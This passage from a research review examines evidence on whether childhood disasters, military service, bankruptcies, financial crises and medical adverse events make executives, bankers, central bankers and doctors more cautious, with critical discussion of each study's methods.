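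Liao and colleagues' measure of exposure is also incomplete, because their disaster records begin in 1960 but their sample includes anyone born after 1945. An executive born in 1946 turned 14 in 1960, so the records miss any disaster during most of that person's childhood. Some of the executives counted as unexposed must therefore have lived through a disaster. The study's controls for age and calendar year should remove only part of this error.

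### Famine and disease

The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people. In *CEO personal experiences and innovation conservatism*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied companies listed in mainland China between 2009 and 2019. Companies whose chief executives had lived through the famine early in life applied for fewer patents, spent less on research and got less innovation from what they spent. They also financed themselves more conservatively.

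The result is in the direction we would expect from an extreme catastrophe. However, because the famine was nationwide, Dong and colleagues expect almost every executive born before 1959 to have experienced it. Exposure therefore depends on year of birth, and every exposed executive was at least 50 when the study period began. Older executives might favour safer projects for many other reasons, such as being close to retirement or having been educated under Mao. Controlling for age only partly solves this problem, because age and exposure overlap so heavily. Comparing executives from provinces where the famine was severe with those from less affected provinces would be much more convincing.

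Ru, Yang and Zou found, as Adra and colleagues summarise the work, that chief executives who had lived through severe disease outbreaks early in life responded more cautiously to COVID-19. Their companies slowed the growth of investment and wrote more pessimistically about the future, most of all in the industries that the pandemic hit hardest. People from Hubei likewise kept their distance from others after the first outbreak but gambled like everyone else. Caution seems easier to find when the new danger resembles the old one. But slower investment protects a company's finances, and is little evidence of whether its workers were safer.

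### One account or many?

The studies disagree partly because "exposure" has a different meaning in almost every one.

| Study | What counts as exposure | Ages | What it measures | Result after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernile and colleagues | Disaster deaths per resident of birth county; top tenth is "extreme" | 5–15 | Debt, cash, takeovers, volatility | Bolder if moderate, more cautious if extreme |
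| Adra and colleagues | Disaster deaths per resident; top tenth of the exposed is "extreme" | 5–15 | Investment after monetary surprises | Bolder if moderate, little difference if extreme |
| Li and colleagues (hedging) | At least one natural disaster | 5–15, or under 5 | Use of derivatives | More cautious |
| Li and colleagues (debt) | At least one significant natural disaster | 5–15, or 5–10 | Bonds against bank loans | More bonds, which the researchers read as bolder |
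| Qiu, Magnan and Wang | Top tenth by economic damage | 5–15 | Workplace injuries | Fewer injuries |
| Liao and colleagues | At least one fatal disaster in birth county | 5–15 | Environmental ratings | Fewer concerns |
| O'Sullivan and colleagues | Disasters with significant loss of life | Childhood and early adolescence | Social performance | Better |
| Dong and colleagues | Birth before 1959 | Early life | Patent applications | Fewer |
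| Ru, Yang and Zou | Severe disease outbreaks | Early life | Response to COVID-19 | More cautious |

The share of executives who count as exposed varies more than the studies' definitions would suggest. Bernile and colleagues found that 67% came from a county with a *fatal* disaster. The hedging and debt studies count any disaster, including those that killed nobody, which should give higher figures, yet they report only 21.5% of observations and 12% of executives. Both presumably leave out smaller disasters, and the cutoff they use could matter a great deal. Liao and colleagues found 29% for fatal disasters, less than half of Bernile and colleagues' figure, probably because their records start so late.

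For severe disasters, the simplest account of the results is that people who grew up amid serious destruction tend to be more careful in general. Economic damage and deaths were closely correlated in Bernile and colleagues' data, so the executives whose companies had fewer workplace injuries probably resemble the extreme group, who were careful with money as well. The evidence therefore doesn't require that survivors of severe disasters become bolder with money but more careful with people.

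The idea fits the evidence better for moderate exposure. Most executives from a county with a fatal disaster fall into Bernile and colleagues' moderate group, which borrowed more, and Liao and colleagues found fewer environmental concerns at companies run by executives who met a similar test. But the hedging result doesn't fit, because executives in that study were careful with money after any disaster the study counted. The idea also needs evidence that the same executives take more financial risk while running safer workplaces, and none of these studies shows that.

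Alternatively, researchers may have had enough freedom to find whatever pattern their data happened to contain. They can measure exposure by disasters, deaths or economic damage, and set the threshold at one event, the top tenth or the top twentieth. They can look at ages below 5, 5 to 10 or 5 to 15, and use the county of birth or of upbringing. These choices give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 definitions of exposure, before anyone picks a corporate decision to study. Researchers can also find a psychological explanation for a result in either direction.

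This criticism applies more to later studies than to Bernile and colleagues, who still found the inverse-U when they tried several thresholds, a shorter age window and economic damage in place of deaths. Most later researchers kept the ages of 5 to 15, which somewhat limits their freedom to choose a definition of exposure. Across the studies as a whole, though, a new outcome often comes with a new definition. A better test would fix one definition in advance and apply it to debt, hedging, injuries and pollution in the same set of companies.

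Several studies, using different definitions and outcomes, found a stronger link with childhood disasters where executives faced fewer checks on their decisions. These were companies with less independent boards in the investment study, weaker governance in the hedging study, and more powerful executives in the injury study. In the debt study, the link appeared only where most directors had been appointed during the executive's tenure. We would expect this pattern if executives' own preferences were affecting company decisions, because a strong board can overrule them. A board can restrain boldness as well as caution, so a powerful executive who lived through a disaster could make a company either safer or more reckless.

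## Are executives who served in the military more cautious?

Researchers usually have to guess from an executive's birthplace whether they lived through a natural disaster. Military service is easier to trace because executives list it in their biographies. But those entries mostly give dates and a branch, and rarely mention combat. Many people serve without seeing combat, so veterans have not necessarily lived through a catastrophe.

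### Investment, fraud and downturns

In *Military CEOs*, Benmelech and Frydman (2014) studied 4,013 chief executives of 2,402 large American companies between 1980 and 2006. In 1980, 59% of the chief executives had served in the military. By 2006 the share had fallen to 6.2% as the generations that fought in the Second World War and Korea retired. Few of the veterans had been career soldiers. They had served just under four years on average, and about 90% of those with a known rank had been junior officers.

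Companies led by veterans spent less on buildings and equipment. This investment averaged about 8% of assets a year, and it was roughly 0.6 percentage points (8.1%) lower under veterans. These companies also spent 10.7% less on research and development and had 5% to 6% less debt. Lower research spending isn't a clear sign of caution with dangerous technology, because it can include cuts to safety research.

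Benmelech and Frydman found no reliable difference between veterans' companies and others in takeovers, dividends, profitability or overall market valuation. They warn that because they tested eight outcomes, some differences could appear by chance. The results also depend on statistical adjustments. Before adjustment, veterans' companies invested slightly more on average than others and carried more debt. Adjusting makes sense because veterans tended to run companies in earlier years and in different industries, but an error in the adjustments could change the result.

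The difference in fraud was much larger. Using shareholder lawsuits over alleged frauds between 1994 and 2004, Benmelech and Frydman estimate that having a veteran in charge reduced the chance of a fraud starting by 70% of the average rate. In the raw data, frauds began in 1.0% of company-years under other executives and 0.3% under veterans. But the data include only 1,814 company-years under veterans, so 0.3% is about five cases, and three more would have narrowed the gap considerably. The lawsuit data also exclude any fraud that nobody discovered.

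Companies run by veterans did better than others when their industry was doing badly. In such years, companies' market value fell relative to the book value of their assets, but the fall was about 70% smaller at companies run by veterans. These companies may have done worse in booms, but that result was not statistically significant. One explanation for their better results in downturns is that veterans stay calm under pressure. Another is that they had taken fewer risks beforehand. In support of this, *Taming the black swan* (Wang, Zhang and Jia, 2024) found that companies run by veterans took less risk before a shock, which helped them withstand it.

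### Who serves, and who hires veterans

People who enlist may already be more careful or more willing to follow rules than others. Benmelech and Frydman tried to avoid this selection effect by using year of birth. The American draft took far more men from some birth years than from others, so two men with the same character could have had very different chances of serving. In their strictest test, they compared executives born from 1931 to 1936, who were more likely to be of draft age during the Korean War, with those born from 1937 to 1942, who turned 18 after it. The older group was 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to have served.

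The method attributes the difference in investment between the two groups to the difference in service. If the older group invested one percentage point less and was 20 points more likely to have served, the method would imply that service lowers investment by 1 ÷ 0.2, or five, percentage points. Benmelech and Frydman estimated that service lowers investment by about 42% of the average, five times as much as their simpler comparison suggested. They also found lower research spending, but the fraud result was no longer statistically significant.

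Benmelech and Frydman take the larger estimate as a sign that the simpler comparison understates the effect of service. But the larger estimate could also be unreliable, because the method magnifies any other difference between the two groups along with the effect of service. The older men, for instance, were born during the worst years of the Great Depression, and Benmelech and Frydman accept that events other than military service could have shaped the two groups differently.

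Year of birth also doesn't explain why a particular company hired a veteran. Boards of conservative companies may prefer veterans, and too few companies in Benmelech and Frydman's data switched between veterans and non-veterans to compare each company with itself, as Bernile and colleagues did. Benmelech and Frydman found no sign that companies had been cutting investment before they hired a veteran, but those companies could have been conservative all along. They therefore describe their findings as an "association (but not necessarily a causal relation)."

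### The disagreement about debt

Malmendier, Tate and Yan (2011), in *Overconfidence and Early-life Experiences*, found that companies borrow more under chief executives who served in the military. Their data on military service cover 285 chief executives of large American companies between 1980 and 1994, 64 of whom had served. A company's debt was higher under a veteran than under its other chief executives, by 13% of the average level. Most of the effect came from veterans of the Second World War, whose companies had debt 25% above the average. The business press was also less likely to call veterans "cautious", "conservative" or "steady". Malmendier and colleagues draw on psychological research suggesting that combat convinces people they can handle stressful and risky situations.

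The two studies might disagree because they cover different generations of veterans. Many chief executives between 1980 and 1994 were old enough to have served in the Second World War, while Benmelech and Frydman's sample runs to 2006 and includes more people who served later. Both studies could be right if combat makes people bolder and peacetime service makes them more careful. This pattern would be the reverse of the one Horowitz and Stam suggest for heads of state.

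The studies also make different comparisons. Malmendier and colleagues compared each company with itself as it switched between executives with and without military service, which is better in principle. But Benmelech and Frydman thought such switches were too rare to use, even among 2,402 companies. A result based on 64 veterans must depend on a small number of companies, and the 13% difference was only weakly significant.

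Malmendier and colleagues mainly measured debt as a share of debt plus the market value of the company's shares. A company with $30 million of debt and $70 million of shares has a ratio of 30%. If the shares fall to $45 million, the ratio rises to 40%, even though the company has borrowed nothing more. Their results were weaker when they used the accounting value of the shares instead. But Benmelech and Frydman also tried a measure based on market value and found lower debt under veterans, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement.

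The two studies seem to disagree about who was a veteran. Malmendier and colleagues count a veteran as chief executive in 22% of company-years between 1980 and 1994, while Benmelech and Frydman count 59% of chief executives as veterans in 1980. Both studies drew on Who's Who directories and Forbes lists of large companies. The share of veterans fell throughout the period, but the gap looks too wide for that alone to explain. Malmendier and colleagues may have counted some veterans as civilians, though such errors usually hide a real difference between the two groups.

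Neither result on debt is strong. Benmelech and Frydman's result disappeared when they left out people who had served for more than six years. *Upholding integrity* (Vu, Dang and colleagues, 2025) cites two other studies in which military experience explained little about companies' debt or takeovers. Military service may have no consistent effect on borrowing.

### Rules and accountability

Researchers agree more about whether veterans follow rules. In *Managerial Characteristics and Corporate Taxes* (2014), Law and Mills identified the backgrounds of 4,886 chief executives of American companies between 1992 and 2011. Companies run by veterans had fewer operations in tax havens and paid 1 to 2 percentage points more of their profits in tax, or about $1 million to $2 million a year for a typical company. Veterans were also less likely to face class-action lawsuits, restate their accounts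 or backdate stock options, though the differences were only one or two percentage points.

Companies led by veterans also set aside 50% to 60% less money for tax breaks that the authorities might disallow. Law and Mills infer from this that veterans claimed fewer doubtful breaks. They acknowledge that veterans could have claimed as many and set aside less to cover them, which would be less cautious. The higher tax payments make the first explanation more likely. Like Benmelech and Frydman, Law and Mills can't fully separate the effect of service from boards' choice of whom to hire.

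Paying more tax is cautious only in a narrow sense. It lowers the risk of a dispute with the authorities, but an executive might do it just because it seems right. The two motives could lead to different decisions about dangerous technology. Someone who follows rules will probably respect an existing safety limit, but may not notice a danger that the rules don't cover.

Veterans on boards seem to be strict with other people too. Pavićević and Keil (2025), in *The role of military directors in holding the CEO accountable*, found that boards with military directors were more likely to dismiss the chief executive when a company performed poorly. They studied 865 American companies between 2010 and 2020, according to Kanebridge News' *CEOs Face More Accountability When a Board Member Has Military Experience*. When companies did much worse than the rest of their industry, about 2.1% of chief executives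 lost their jobs. The figure was 2.9% with one military director, 3.9% with two and 5.2% with three.

Even with three military directors, about 95% of these executives kept their jobs. The link disappeared where the chief executive also chaired the board. Pavićević and Keil interviewed 20 military directors and found a strong emphasis on personal accountability, which one director called "part of the discipline we grew up with in the military." A board that dismisses people for poor results may be good at enforcing standards. But if results are judged by profit, as they were here, the threat of dismissal could also push an executive to cut spending on safety.

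Vu and colleagues studied how easily investors could trade companies' shares, using 14,192 company-years from 1993 to 2013. Trading was easier at companies led by veterans, where the gap between buying and selling prices was about 7.4% narrower. The relationship held when the researchers compared each company with itself over time, which Benmelech and Frydman could not do. Trading became easier when a veteran replaced a non-veteran and harder after the opposite change. Companies led by veterans also had steadier earnings and a lower risk of default, both of which suggest financial caution.

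However, some of the trading effect may come from investors' beliefs about veterans. The effect was stronger when public trust in the military was high and weaker during a sexual misconduct scandal at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas. The scandal might have made investors less willing to trust veterans, but it wouldn't have changed an executive's character. Investors' beliefs matter less for default risk and earnings, which depend more on what the company does.

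### Service is not the same as combat

None of these researchers had a record of which executives had fought. They used the branch or dates of service instead, but neither reliably indicates who fought.

Benmelech and Frydman used the Marines as a stand-in for people with combat experience. Marines did no better or worse than other veterans, either in normal times or in downturns. But only 69 of the executives had been Marines, and the margin of error was wide. The extra benefit of having been a Marine in a downturn could be zero, or it could be twice the benefit found for veterans in general. Marines can also spend their whole service in peacetime, while many people in the other branches have fought.

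Malmendier and colleagues used service in the Second World War as a substitute for direct experience of war. They counted anyone who served in any year from 1941 to 1945, so someone who spent 1944 in a supply office in Ohio would count the same as someone who landed in Normandy. The draft makes it less likely that these veterans were simply people who liked risk, but they belonged to a particular generation and had served on the winning side. Malmendier and colleagues suggest that the war may have taught these veterans to associate aggression with success, which is a different lesson from the one they might have learned by seeing what war destroys.

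Law and Mills compared executives who joined the military during a major war with those who joined in peacetime and found no difference in taxes. They also found none when they looked at the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam separately. Army and Marine veterans paid higher tax rates than other executives, while Navy and Air Force veterans did not. That could be an effect of ground combat, but the difference between branches disappeared when Law and Mills corrected for the uneven numbers from each.

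If combat made executives more cautious, those who served longer should also be more cautious, since they had more chances to see fighting. But length of service made no difference to taxes, and in Benmelech and Frydman's data, the lower investment and research spending came mainly from people who had served for four years or less. In Brooks's *Looking for a Trustworthy CEO?* (2017), Mills says that the tax effect must come from "early training, out of boot camp, or unit-level loyalty." Nobody tested that explanation directly, and people who served briefly may have differed from other recruits to begin with. Still, Mills's explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that these executives learned caution from combat.

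A better study would use military records to compare executives drafted in the same year who saw combat with those who served at home. It would also need to measure injuries or accidents at their companies, since the outcomes here all concern money, accounts, taxes or dismissals.

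## Do executives, bankers and boards grow more cautious after a business failure or an economic crisis?

A bankruptcy or financial crisis has much more to do with most of an executive's decisions than a war or natural disaster does, so any lesson in financial caution should be easier to learn from it. Depressions and banking collapses can count as catastrophes, though one company's bankruptcy usually doesn't.

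### Investors who lived through bad markets

In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007 and found that people who had lived through low stock returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares. Those who did own shares put a smaller fraction of their liquid assets into them. The comparison controls for age and calendar year, so the differences don't simply reflect old people being more careful than young ones.

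Malmendier and Nagel summarise a person's experience as a weighted average of the market's return in each year of their life:

experienced return = w(1) × R(1) + w(2) × R(2) + … + w(age − 1) × R(age − 1)

Here R(k) is the return k years ago and w(k) is the weight on that year:

w(k) = (age − k)^λ ÷ [(age − 1)^λ + (age − 2)^λ + … + 1^λ]

The researchers estimate λ from people's investments. A λ of zero would mean every year counts equally, but they find a positive λ, which means recent years count more.

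Suppose λ is 1 and shares returned 8% every year until last year, when they fell 40%. For a 20-year-old, last year has a weight of 19 ÷ 190, or 10%, and the experienced return drops from 8% to 3.2%. For a 60-year-old, the weight is only 3.3%, and the experienced return drops less, to 6.4%. If shares go back to returning 8% a year, the younger person's experienced return will have recovered to about 7.3% by the age of 50, still short of 8%.

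Nagel told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) that conventional economic models don't distinguish between living through the Depression and reading about it. The survey results suggest a difference, but they don't show a general fear of risk. People who had experienced poor stock returns were also more pessimistic about future returns, so some of their caution was a change in risk perception. People who had experienced poor bond returns were less likely to own bonds.

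How economic experience affects people may also depend on what they were taught about markets. Cordes and Dierkes (2017), in *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, found that Germans raised in the West were more likely to own shares if they had lived through stronger economic growth, but found no such link among those raised in the East.

### Managers who had seen a company in trouble

Executives seem to react similarly. Dittmar and Duchin (2016), in *Looking in the Rearview Mirror*, traced the careers of more than 9,000 managers, some of whom had worked at a company in financial distress. When managers with that experience became chief executives, their companies had less debt, saved more cash and invested less than others. The difference was larger if the distress was recent or came at an important point in the manager's career. It was also larger at poorly governed companies,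 much as in the studies of childhood disasters.

A chief executive whose own company got into trouble may have caused the trouble by taking risks. Dittmar and Duchin therefore looked at distress that managers had experienced at other companies and in more junior jobs. They also studied changes of chief executive that had outside causes. But boards still chose the new executives, and a board may be willing to hire someone from a failed company only if that person seems careful. Executives who had been through a failure could then be more cautious than others even if the failure hadn't changed them.

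Starting work in a recession is a milder experience, but it is also associated with caution. Antoinette Schoar and Luo Zuo found that managers who entered the labour market in a recession later ran companies with lower overheads and less debt. These managers also tend to end up at smaller companies, which may explain some of the difference. A later study, *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020), followed 1,683 managers who had worked for at least two companies, which made it possible to separate a manager's influence from the company's existing practices.

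Schoar and colleagues measured beta, which is how strongly a company's share price moves with the market. A company with a beta of 1 typically loses 10% when the market loses 10%. Managers who had started their careers in a recession had an effect on beta 0.24 lower than that of other managers, so the same company might lose about 7.6% under one of them. That 0.24 difference is about two-thirds of the gap between managers at the 25th and 75th percentiles, which is large for something that happened at the start of a career. The researchers warn that companies may pick managers whose style suits them, and that people who change companies may be unusual.

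### Directors who became bolder

Company directors often sit on several boards, so a director can go through a bankruptcy at one company while advising another that is still healthy. Gopalan, Gormley and Kalda (2020), in *It's not so bad*, studied 718 healthy American companies that shared directors with 261 large companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1994 and 2013. The researchers compared the 718 with similar companies in the same industries, for four years before and after each filing.

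The companies took *more* risk after a director's bankruptcy. Relative to the comparison group, their cash fell by 3.4% of assets, and their cash flow and share prices became more volatile. Their chance of leaving the stock market because of bankruptcy, liquidation or poor performance rose by 1.1 percentage points. That increase is large, since *It's Not So Bad* (Gopalan, Gormley and Kalda, 2019), an earlier draft of the paper, puts the yearly chance for companies in general at about 1%.

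Gopalan and colleagues also count a fall in takeovers of unrelated businesses as a sign of boldness, because such takeovers spread a company's risk. Bernile and colleagues, by contrast, counted a rise in takeovers as bold, including takeovers of unrelated businesses. Takeovers are therefore weak evidence in either study, but the results on cash and volatility don't depend on them.

The timing is fairly convincing evidence of a causal effect. The directors had been on the healthy companies' boards for more than six years on average, yet risk-taking rose only after the bankruptcy. The researchers also looked at 521 companies whose directors had left the failing company at least a year before it filed, and found no change in risk-taking. Being there for the bankruptcy seems to have mattered, although directors who leave a year early may be warier or better informed than those who stay.

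Gopalan and colleagues write in *Director Bankruptcy Experience and Corporate Risk Taking* that bankruptcy can be a "liberating or a traumatic experience". Corporate risk-taking rose only after directors had been through bankruptcies that were less costly than average, judged by professional fees, time in court and the fall in the share price. In an earlier draft of the paper, the quick bankruptcies lasted a median of 182 days. Directors lost about 10% of their other board seats in the year after a bankruptcy, but mainly when it had been expensive. The researchers conclude that directors who had been through a less costly bankruptcy came to think of bankruptcy as less costly, but no less likely.

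Those directors may have been right. Economists have long wondered why companies borrow so little when interest payments reduce their taxes, and an exaggerated fear of bankruptcy could be one reason. But fees and share prices don't measure the harm to employees who lose their jobs, so a director could correctly learn that bankruptcy is cheap for the company and its advisers and still underestimate the harm to other people.

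Expensive bankruptcies did not make directors more cautious either, as risk-taking at their other companies showed no clear change. The increase in risk-taking was also confined to directors who were neither executives nor independent, such as former employees or the company's lawyers. Gopalan and colleagues think managers listen to these directors more, but a result that appears in only one of three groups could be partly due to chance.

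### Banks that did badly twice

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and investors around the world rushed to sell risky securities. Robert Rubin, the US Treasury secretary, called it the worst financial crisis in fifty years. In *This Time Is the Same* (2011), Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz asked whether the American banks that suffered most in 1998 had learned enough to do better in the crisis that began in 2007. They studied 347 banks and similar companies that existed in both 1998 and 2006.

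The banks that suffered most in 1998 also did worse in the crisis that began in 2007. For every extra percentage point that a bank's shares lost in 1998, they lost an extra 0.66 points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. By the end of 2009, 26 of the 347 banks (7.5%) had failed. A bank whose shares had fallen 12.5 points further than another's in 1998 was about five percentage points more likely to fail. Share returns in 1997, a calmer year, didn't predict losses in the later crisis, so the link seems to be specific to crises.

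More than half of the banks that did worst in 1998 were not among the worst performers in the next crisis. About 44% of those in the worst-performing third in 1998 were in that group again, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Of the 347 banks, 51 were in the worst-performing third both times, compared with about 39 (a ninth) if performance in the two crises had been unrelated.

About 43% of the banks had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006. If living through 1998 had made these executives careful, the link between the two crises should have been weaker at their banks, but it wasn't. Lehman Brothers was one of these banks. Its chief executive said in March 2008, "We learned a ton in '98", and the bank collapsed that September. However, many of the newer chief executives at the other banks may have lived through 1998 in more junior jobs at the same bank, so the test doesn't cleanly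 separate people with the experience from people without it.

The 51 banks took more risk than other banks before both crises. Their leverage was about 30% higher, meaning they held more assets for each dollar of shareholders' money, and they had grown much faster. They also relied more on short-term funding, which lenders can quickly withdraw. This funding made up 27% of their liabilities in 1997 and 18% in 2006, compared with 9% and 8.5% at other banks.

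Those figures are consistent with some learning. The 51 banks seem to have cut their reliance on short-term funding by a third, though they still used twice as much as other banks. Fahlenbrach and colleagues chose these banks because they did badly in both crises, so the group excludes any bank that changed enough to escape the second. One Goldman Sachs executive, determined after 1998 never to depend on short-term funding again, got permission in 2004 to borrow for longer periods. Fahlenbrach and colleagues acknowledge that banks may also have bought assets that looked safer but turned out not to be.

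Guenzel and Malmendier suggest in *Behavioral Corporate Finance* that executives may learn little from experience because they make many of their biggest decisions rarely, and because they tend to take credit for good results and blame circumstances for bad ones. An executive who believes a loss was almost impossible has no reason to prepare for another one. The head of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that lost 44% of its capital in August 1998, described the crisis as a ten-sigma event, which under the standard statistical model we wouldn't expect to see once in the history of the universe.

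### Why some became careful and others did not

Gopalan and colleagues suspect that their directors reacted differently from Dittmar and Duchin's managers because directors lose less when a company fails. An executive can lose a job and a fortune, while a director may lose only a part-time post. This fits the finding that risk-taking did not rise when the director who had been through the bankruptcy was also an executive of the healthy company. But if personal loss were the whole explanation, the expensive bankruptcies should have made directors more careful, and there is no sign that they did.

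People's prior expectations may matter more. A director who thinks bankruptcy means ruin, and then sees a company back in business after six months, has a reason to fear it less. A director who already expected ruin learns nothing new from an expensive bankruptcy. This could also explain why people who lived through mild disasters in childhood are sometimes bolder. For the directors, this explanation remains a guess, because Gopalan and colleagues inferred the directors' beliefs from what their companies did.

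The evidence is mixed on whether quick recoveries make banks less cautious. The 1998 crisis was short, and bank shares gained 18% on average in the six months after their low point. Fahlenbrach and colleagues tested whether the banks that recovered fastest remembered the recovery more than the losses and so did worse in the next crisis. Those banks did not do reliably worse, though they had more leverage in 2006.

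The business model probably explains more of the banks' behaviour. The managers Dittmar and Duchin studied had moved to new companies, where they could apply what they had learned. A banker who stayed put would have had to persuade colleagues to give up fast growth and cheap funding, possibly for years before another crisis showed that the caution was justified. Fahlenbrach and colleagues note that the risky model may even have been best for shareholders, if the profits in good years outweighed the greater chance of failure. In that case, a bank's executives could have understood the danger and still kept the same model.

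### Central bankers

Central bankers make decisions for the public and have no business model to protect. Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2021), in *The making of hawks and doves*, studied everyone who had served since 1951 on the committee that sets US interest rates. "Hawks" put low inflation first and favour higher rates, while "doves" give more weight to other goals, such as employment (Chicago Policy Review, *Does Personal Experience Affect Monetary Policy Decisions?*).

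The researchers calculated the inflation forecast each member would make based only on the inflation they had lived through. These forecasts helped predict how members voted, how hawkish their speeches sounded and what inflation they publicly projected. The average experience of everyone at a meeting also helped explain the interest rate, so discussion among experts did not cancel out the effect of personal experience.

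The members had the same economic statistics, and inflation had usually not set back their careers. Experience can therefore influence a decision without personal loss or a lack of information. The differences in the members' projections also suggest that experience changed what they expected to happen, not just how much risk they would accept. Some of the effect could come from education, since people who lived through the same inflation also studied economics in the same decades.

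For central bankers, caution about one danger can mean taking more risk with another. A member of a rate-setting committee who remembers high inflation may vote to raise rates early to prevent it, which makes a recession and job losses more likely. An equally cautious member who remembers mass unemployment could vote against the increase. The people who would lose their jobs or savings have no vote on the committee, and they may fear a different danger because of their own experience.

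## Do accidents and near misses make the people who run dangerous technology more careful?

Like central bankers, doctors often have to choose between two dangers. People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, are prone to blood clots that can cause strokes. The drug warfarin makes clots less likely but can cause severe bleeding, so a doctor can harm a patient by prescribing or withholding it. Researchers can therefore compare how doctors react to each kind of harm.

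### Harm from acting and harm from holding back

Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, used health records from Ontario, Canada. They found 530 doctors who had a patient bleed badly on warfarin and who treated other people with atrial fibrillation in the 90 days before and the 90 days after. For each doctor, they compared one patient from before the bleed with one from after it. Because each doctor is compared only with themselves, differences between doctors in training or general attitude to risk can't explain the result.

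The odds that a doctor prescribed warfarin were 21% lower in the first 90 days after a bleed and 40% lower between 91 and 180 days. The 40% drop means the share of patients getting the drug fell from about 48% to about 36%. Some doctors may not have heard about the bleed immediately, which could explain why the reaction grew. The odds were still 28% lower nine months to a year afterwards. Prescriptions for ACE inhibitors, another common type of heart drug, did not change, so the doctors had not become warier of medicines in general.

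Another 704 doctors had a patient who suffered a stroke while *not* taking warfarin. Their warfarin prescribing did not reliably increase afterwards. More than 90% of the patients in the study were at high risk of a stroke, so doctors who prescribed less warfarin after a patient bled probably protected some patients from bleeding but exposed others to strokes.

The difference between how doctors react to strokes and to bleeds may be smaller than it looks. In the second half of the year after a patient's stroke, the odds of prescribing warfarin were 22% to 23% higher than before. That could be chance, but the study was too small to reliably detect an increase of less than about 30%, so doctors may have reacted a little. A doctor is also most likely to have a patient bleed during a spell of heavy prescribing, so some of the fall in prescribing after a bleed could be a return to that doctor's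 usual rate.

Choudhry and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that dramatic events are easy to recall. That alone can't explain why doctors reacted mainly to bleeds, because strokes are dramatic too. The second is that doctors may feel more regret when their own treatment caused the harm. The doctor's part is also easier to see in a bleed, because the patient was taking a drug the doctor had prescribed, whereas a stroke can look like the natural course of the disease.

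If managers of other dangerous technologies react the same way, an accident after they decide to go ahead will make them hesitate, but harm from a delay will affect them much less. Experience would then make them more careful about causing accidents but no better at weighing harm from accidents against harm from delay.

A bad outcome can lead doctors to avoid the method they just used, even if that means intervening more, which isn't the same as being careful. The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions* describes Singh's study of more than 86,000 deliveries at two academic hospitals over 21 years. After a complication in a vaginal or caesarean delivery, doctors were more likely to switch to the other method for their next patient. For example, a doctor whose last patient had bled heavily in a vaginal delivery was more likely to perform a caesarean, even if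 the next patient didn't need one. According to UMass Amherst, Singh points out that switching has no guaranteed benefit and that the wrong method can do lasting harm to mother and child.

The option that feels safe can also depend on what might get a doctor into trouble. A review of interview studies, *Healthcare provider knowledge, beliefs, and attitudes regarding opioids for chronic non-cancer pain*, describes clinicians who became more guarded about prescribing opioids after a patient's overdose or death. With antibiotics, prescribing can be the defensive choice. In *General practitioners’ accounts of negotiating antibiotic prescribing decisions with patients*, one family doctor prescribed more antibiotics after an adverse event unrelated to them and the complaint that followed. Another admitted to prescribing them to avoid complaints. These are a few clinicians' accounts of their own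 behavior, but they suggest that the same kind of scare can lead clinicians to treat more or to treat less.

Fang, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Fear and Risk Perception*, studied how doctors in China reacted to malpractice lawsuits. In a later version, *Fear and Defensive Medicine*, they report that doctors turned away high-risk patients, operated less and ordered more tests, but that their patients did no better. Doctors in departments not involved in the lawsuit reacted too. The reaction was about as strong when the hospital won as when it lost, and much stronger after a violent assault on a colleague, so fear probably mattered more than money. It disappeared within ten weeks, far sooner than the reaction to a bleed in Ontario. The doctors were mainly protecting themselves, and patients who needed risky treatment may have been worse off as a result.

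### Surgeons and their colleagues

Prescriptions show what doctors chose to do, but not whether they became better at avoiding harm. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) looked at deaths instead. It followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts for ten years from October 1999, while they were learning a new kind of bypass operation that let them work on a beating heart instead of stopping it. The data cover about 6,500 operations, and about 3% of the patients died in hospital.

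Surgeons did worse after their own patients died. The estimates imply that each earlier death raised the odds of the next patient dying by about 19%, which would take a 3% risk to about 3.5%. Each patient who survived lowered the odds by about 0.7%. Each death among the patients of other surgeons at the same hospital was associated with about 3.5% lower odds, though that estimate was only weakly significant. Deaths at other hospitals made no reliable difference.

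KC and colleagues explain this by how people assign blame. Surgeons, like executives, may blame their own failures on circumstances but a colleague's failures on the colleague. A surgeon who believes that a patient was too ill to save has no reason to change technique, while a colleague may look for the mistake. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers had no record of what the surgeons thought. KC and colleagues did find that surgeons with more past successes learned more from their own failures, perhaps because confident surgeons find it easier to admit mistakes.

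Surgeons with several patient deaths could also have been getting harder cases. The researchers adjusted for patients' recorded health problems and found that surgeons with more past deaths did not later operate on patients with higher recorded risks. They accept that risks missing from the records may have changed over time. If the result is right, it contradicts the idea that direct experience is the best teacher, because the surgeons who improved after a death were those who had not performed the operation but worked close enough to hear about it.

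### What organisations learn from failure

An organisation could become safer after a failure if colleagues learn from it, even when the person responsible does not. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit. The chance of a successful launch rose with the number of past failures. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

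A launch failure can be a useful lesson because it is hard to hide, as University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) points out, and because it can set off a large investigation. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, a special commission reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews within months, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Few surgeons could study a single death that closely. KC and colleagues also speculate that organisations learn from big failures because they fire the manager in charge and keep the people who watched.

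However, the launch result may be partly a statistical illusion. Researchers in this field often predict each outcome from running totals of past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tested that method on 1,000 randomly generated outcomes, each with a 1% chance of failure. There was nothing to learn in this data, but the method still showed past failures making later ones less likely.

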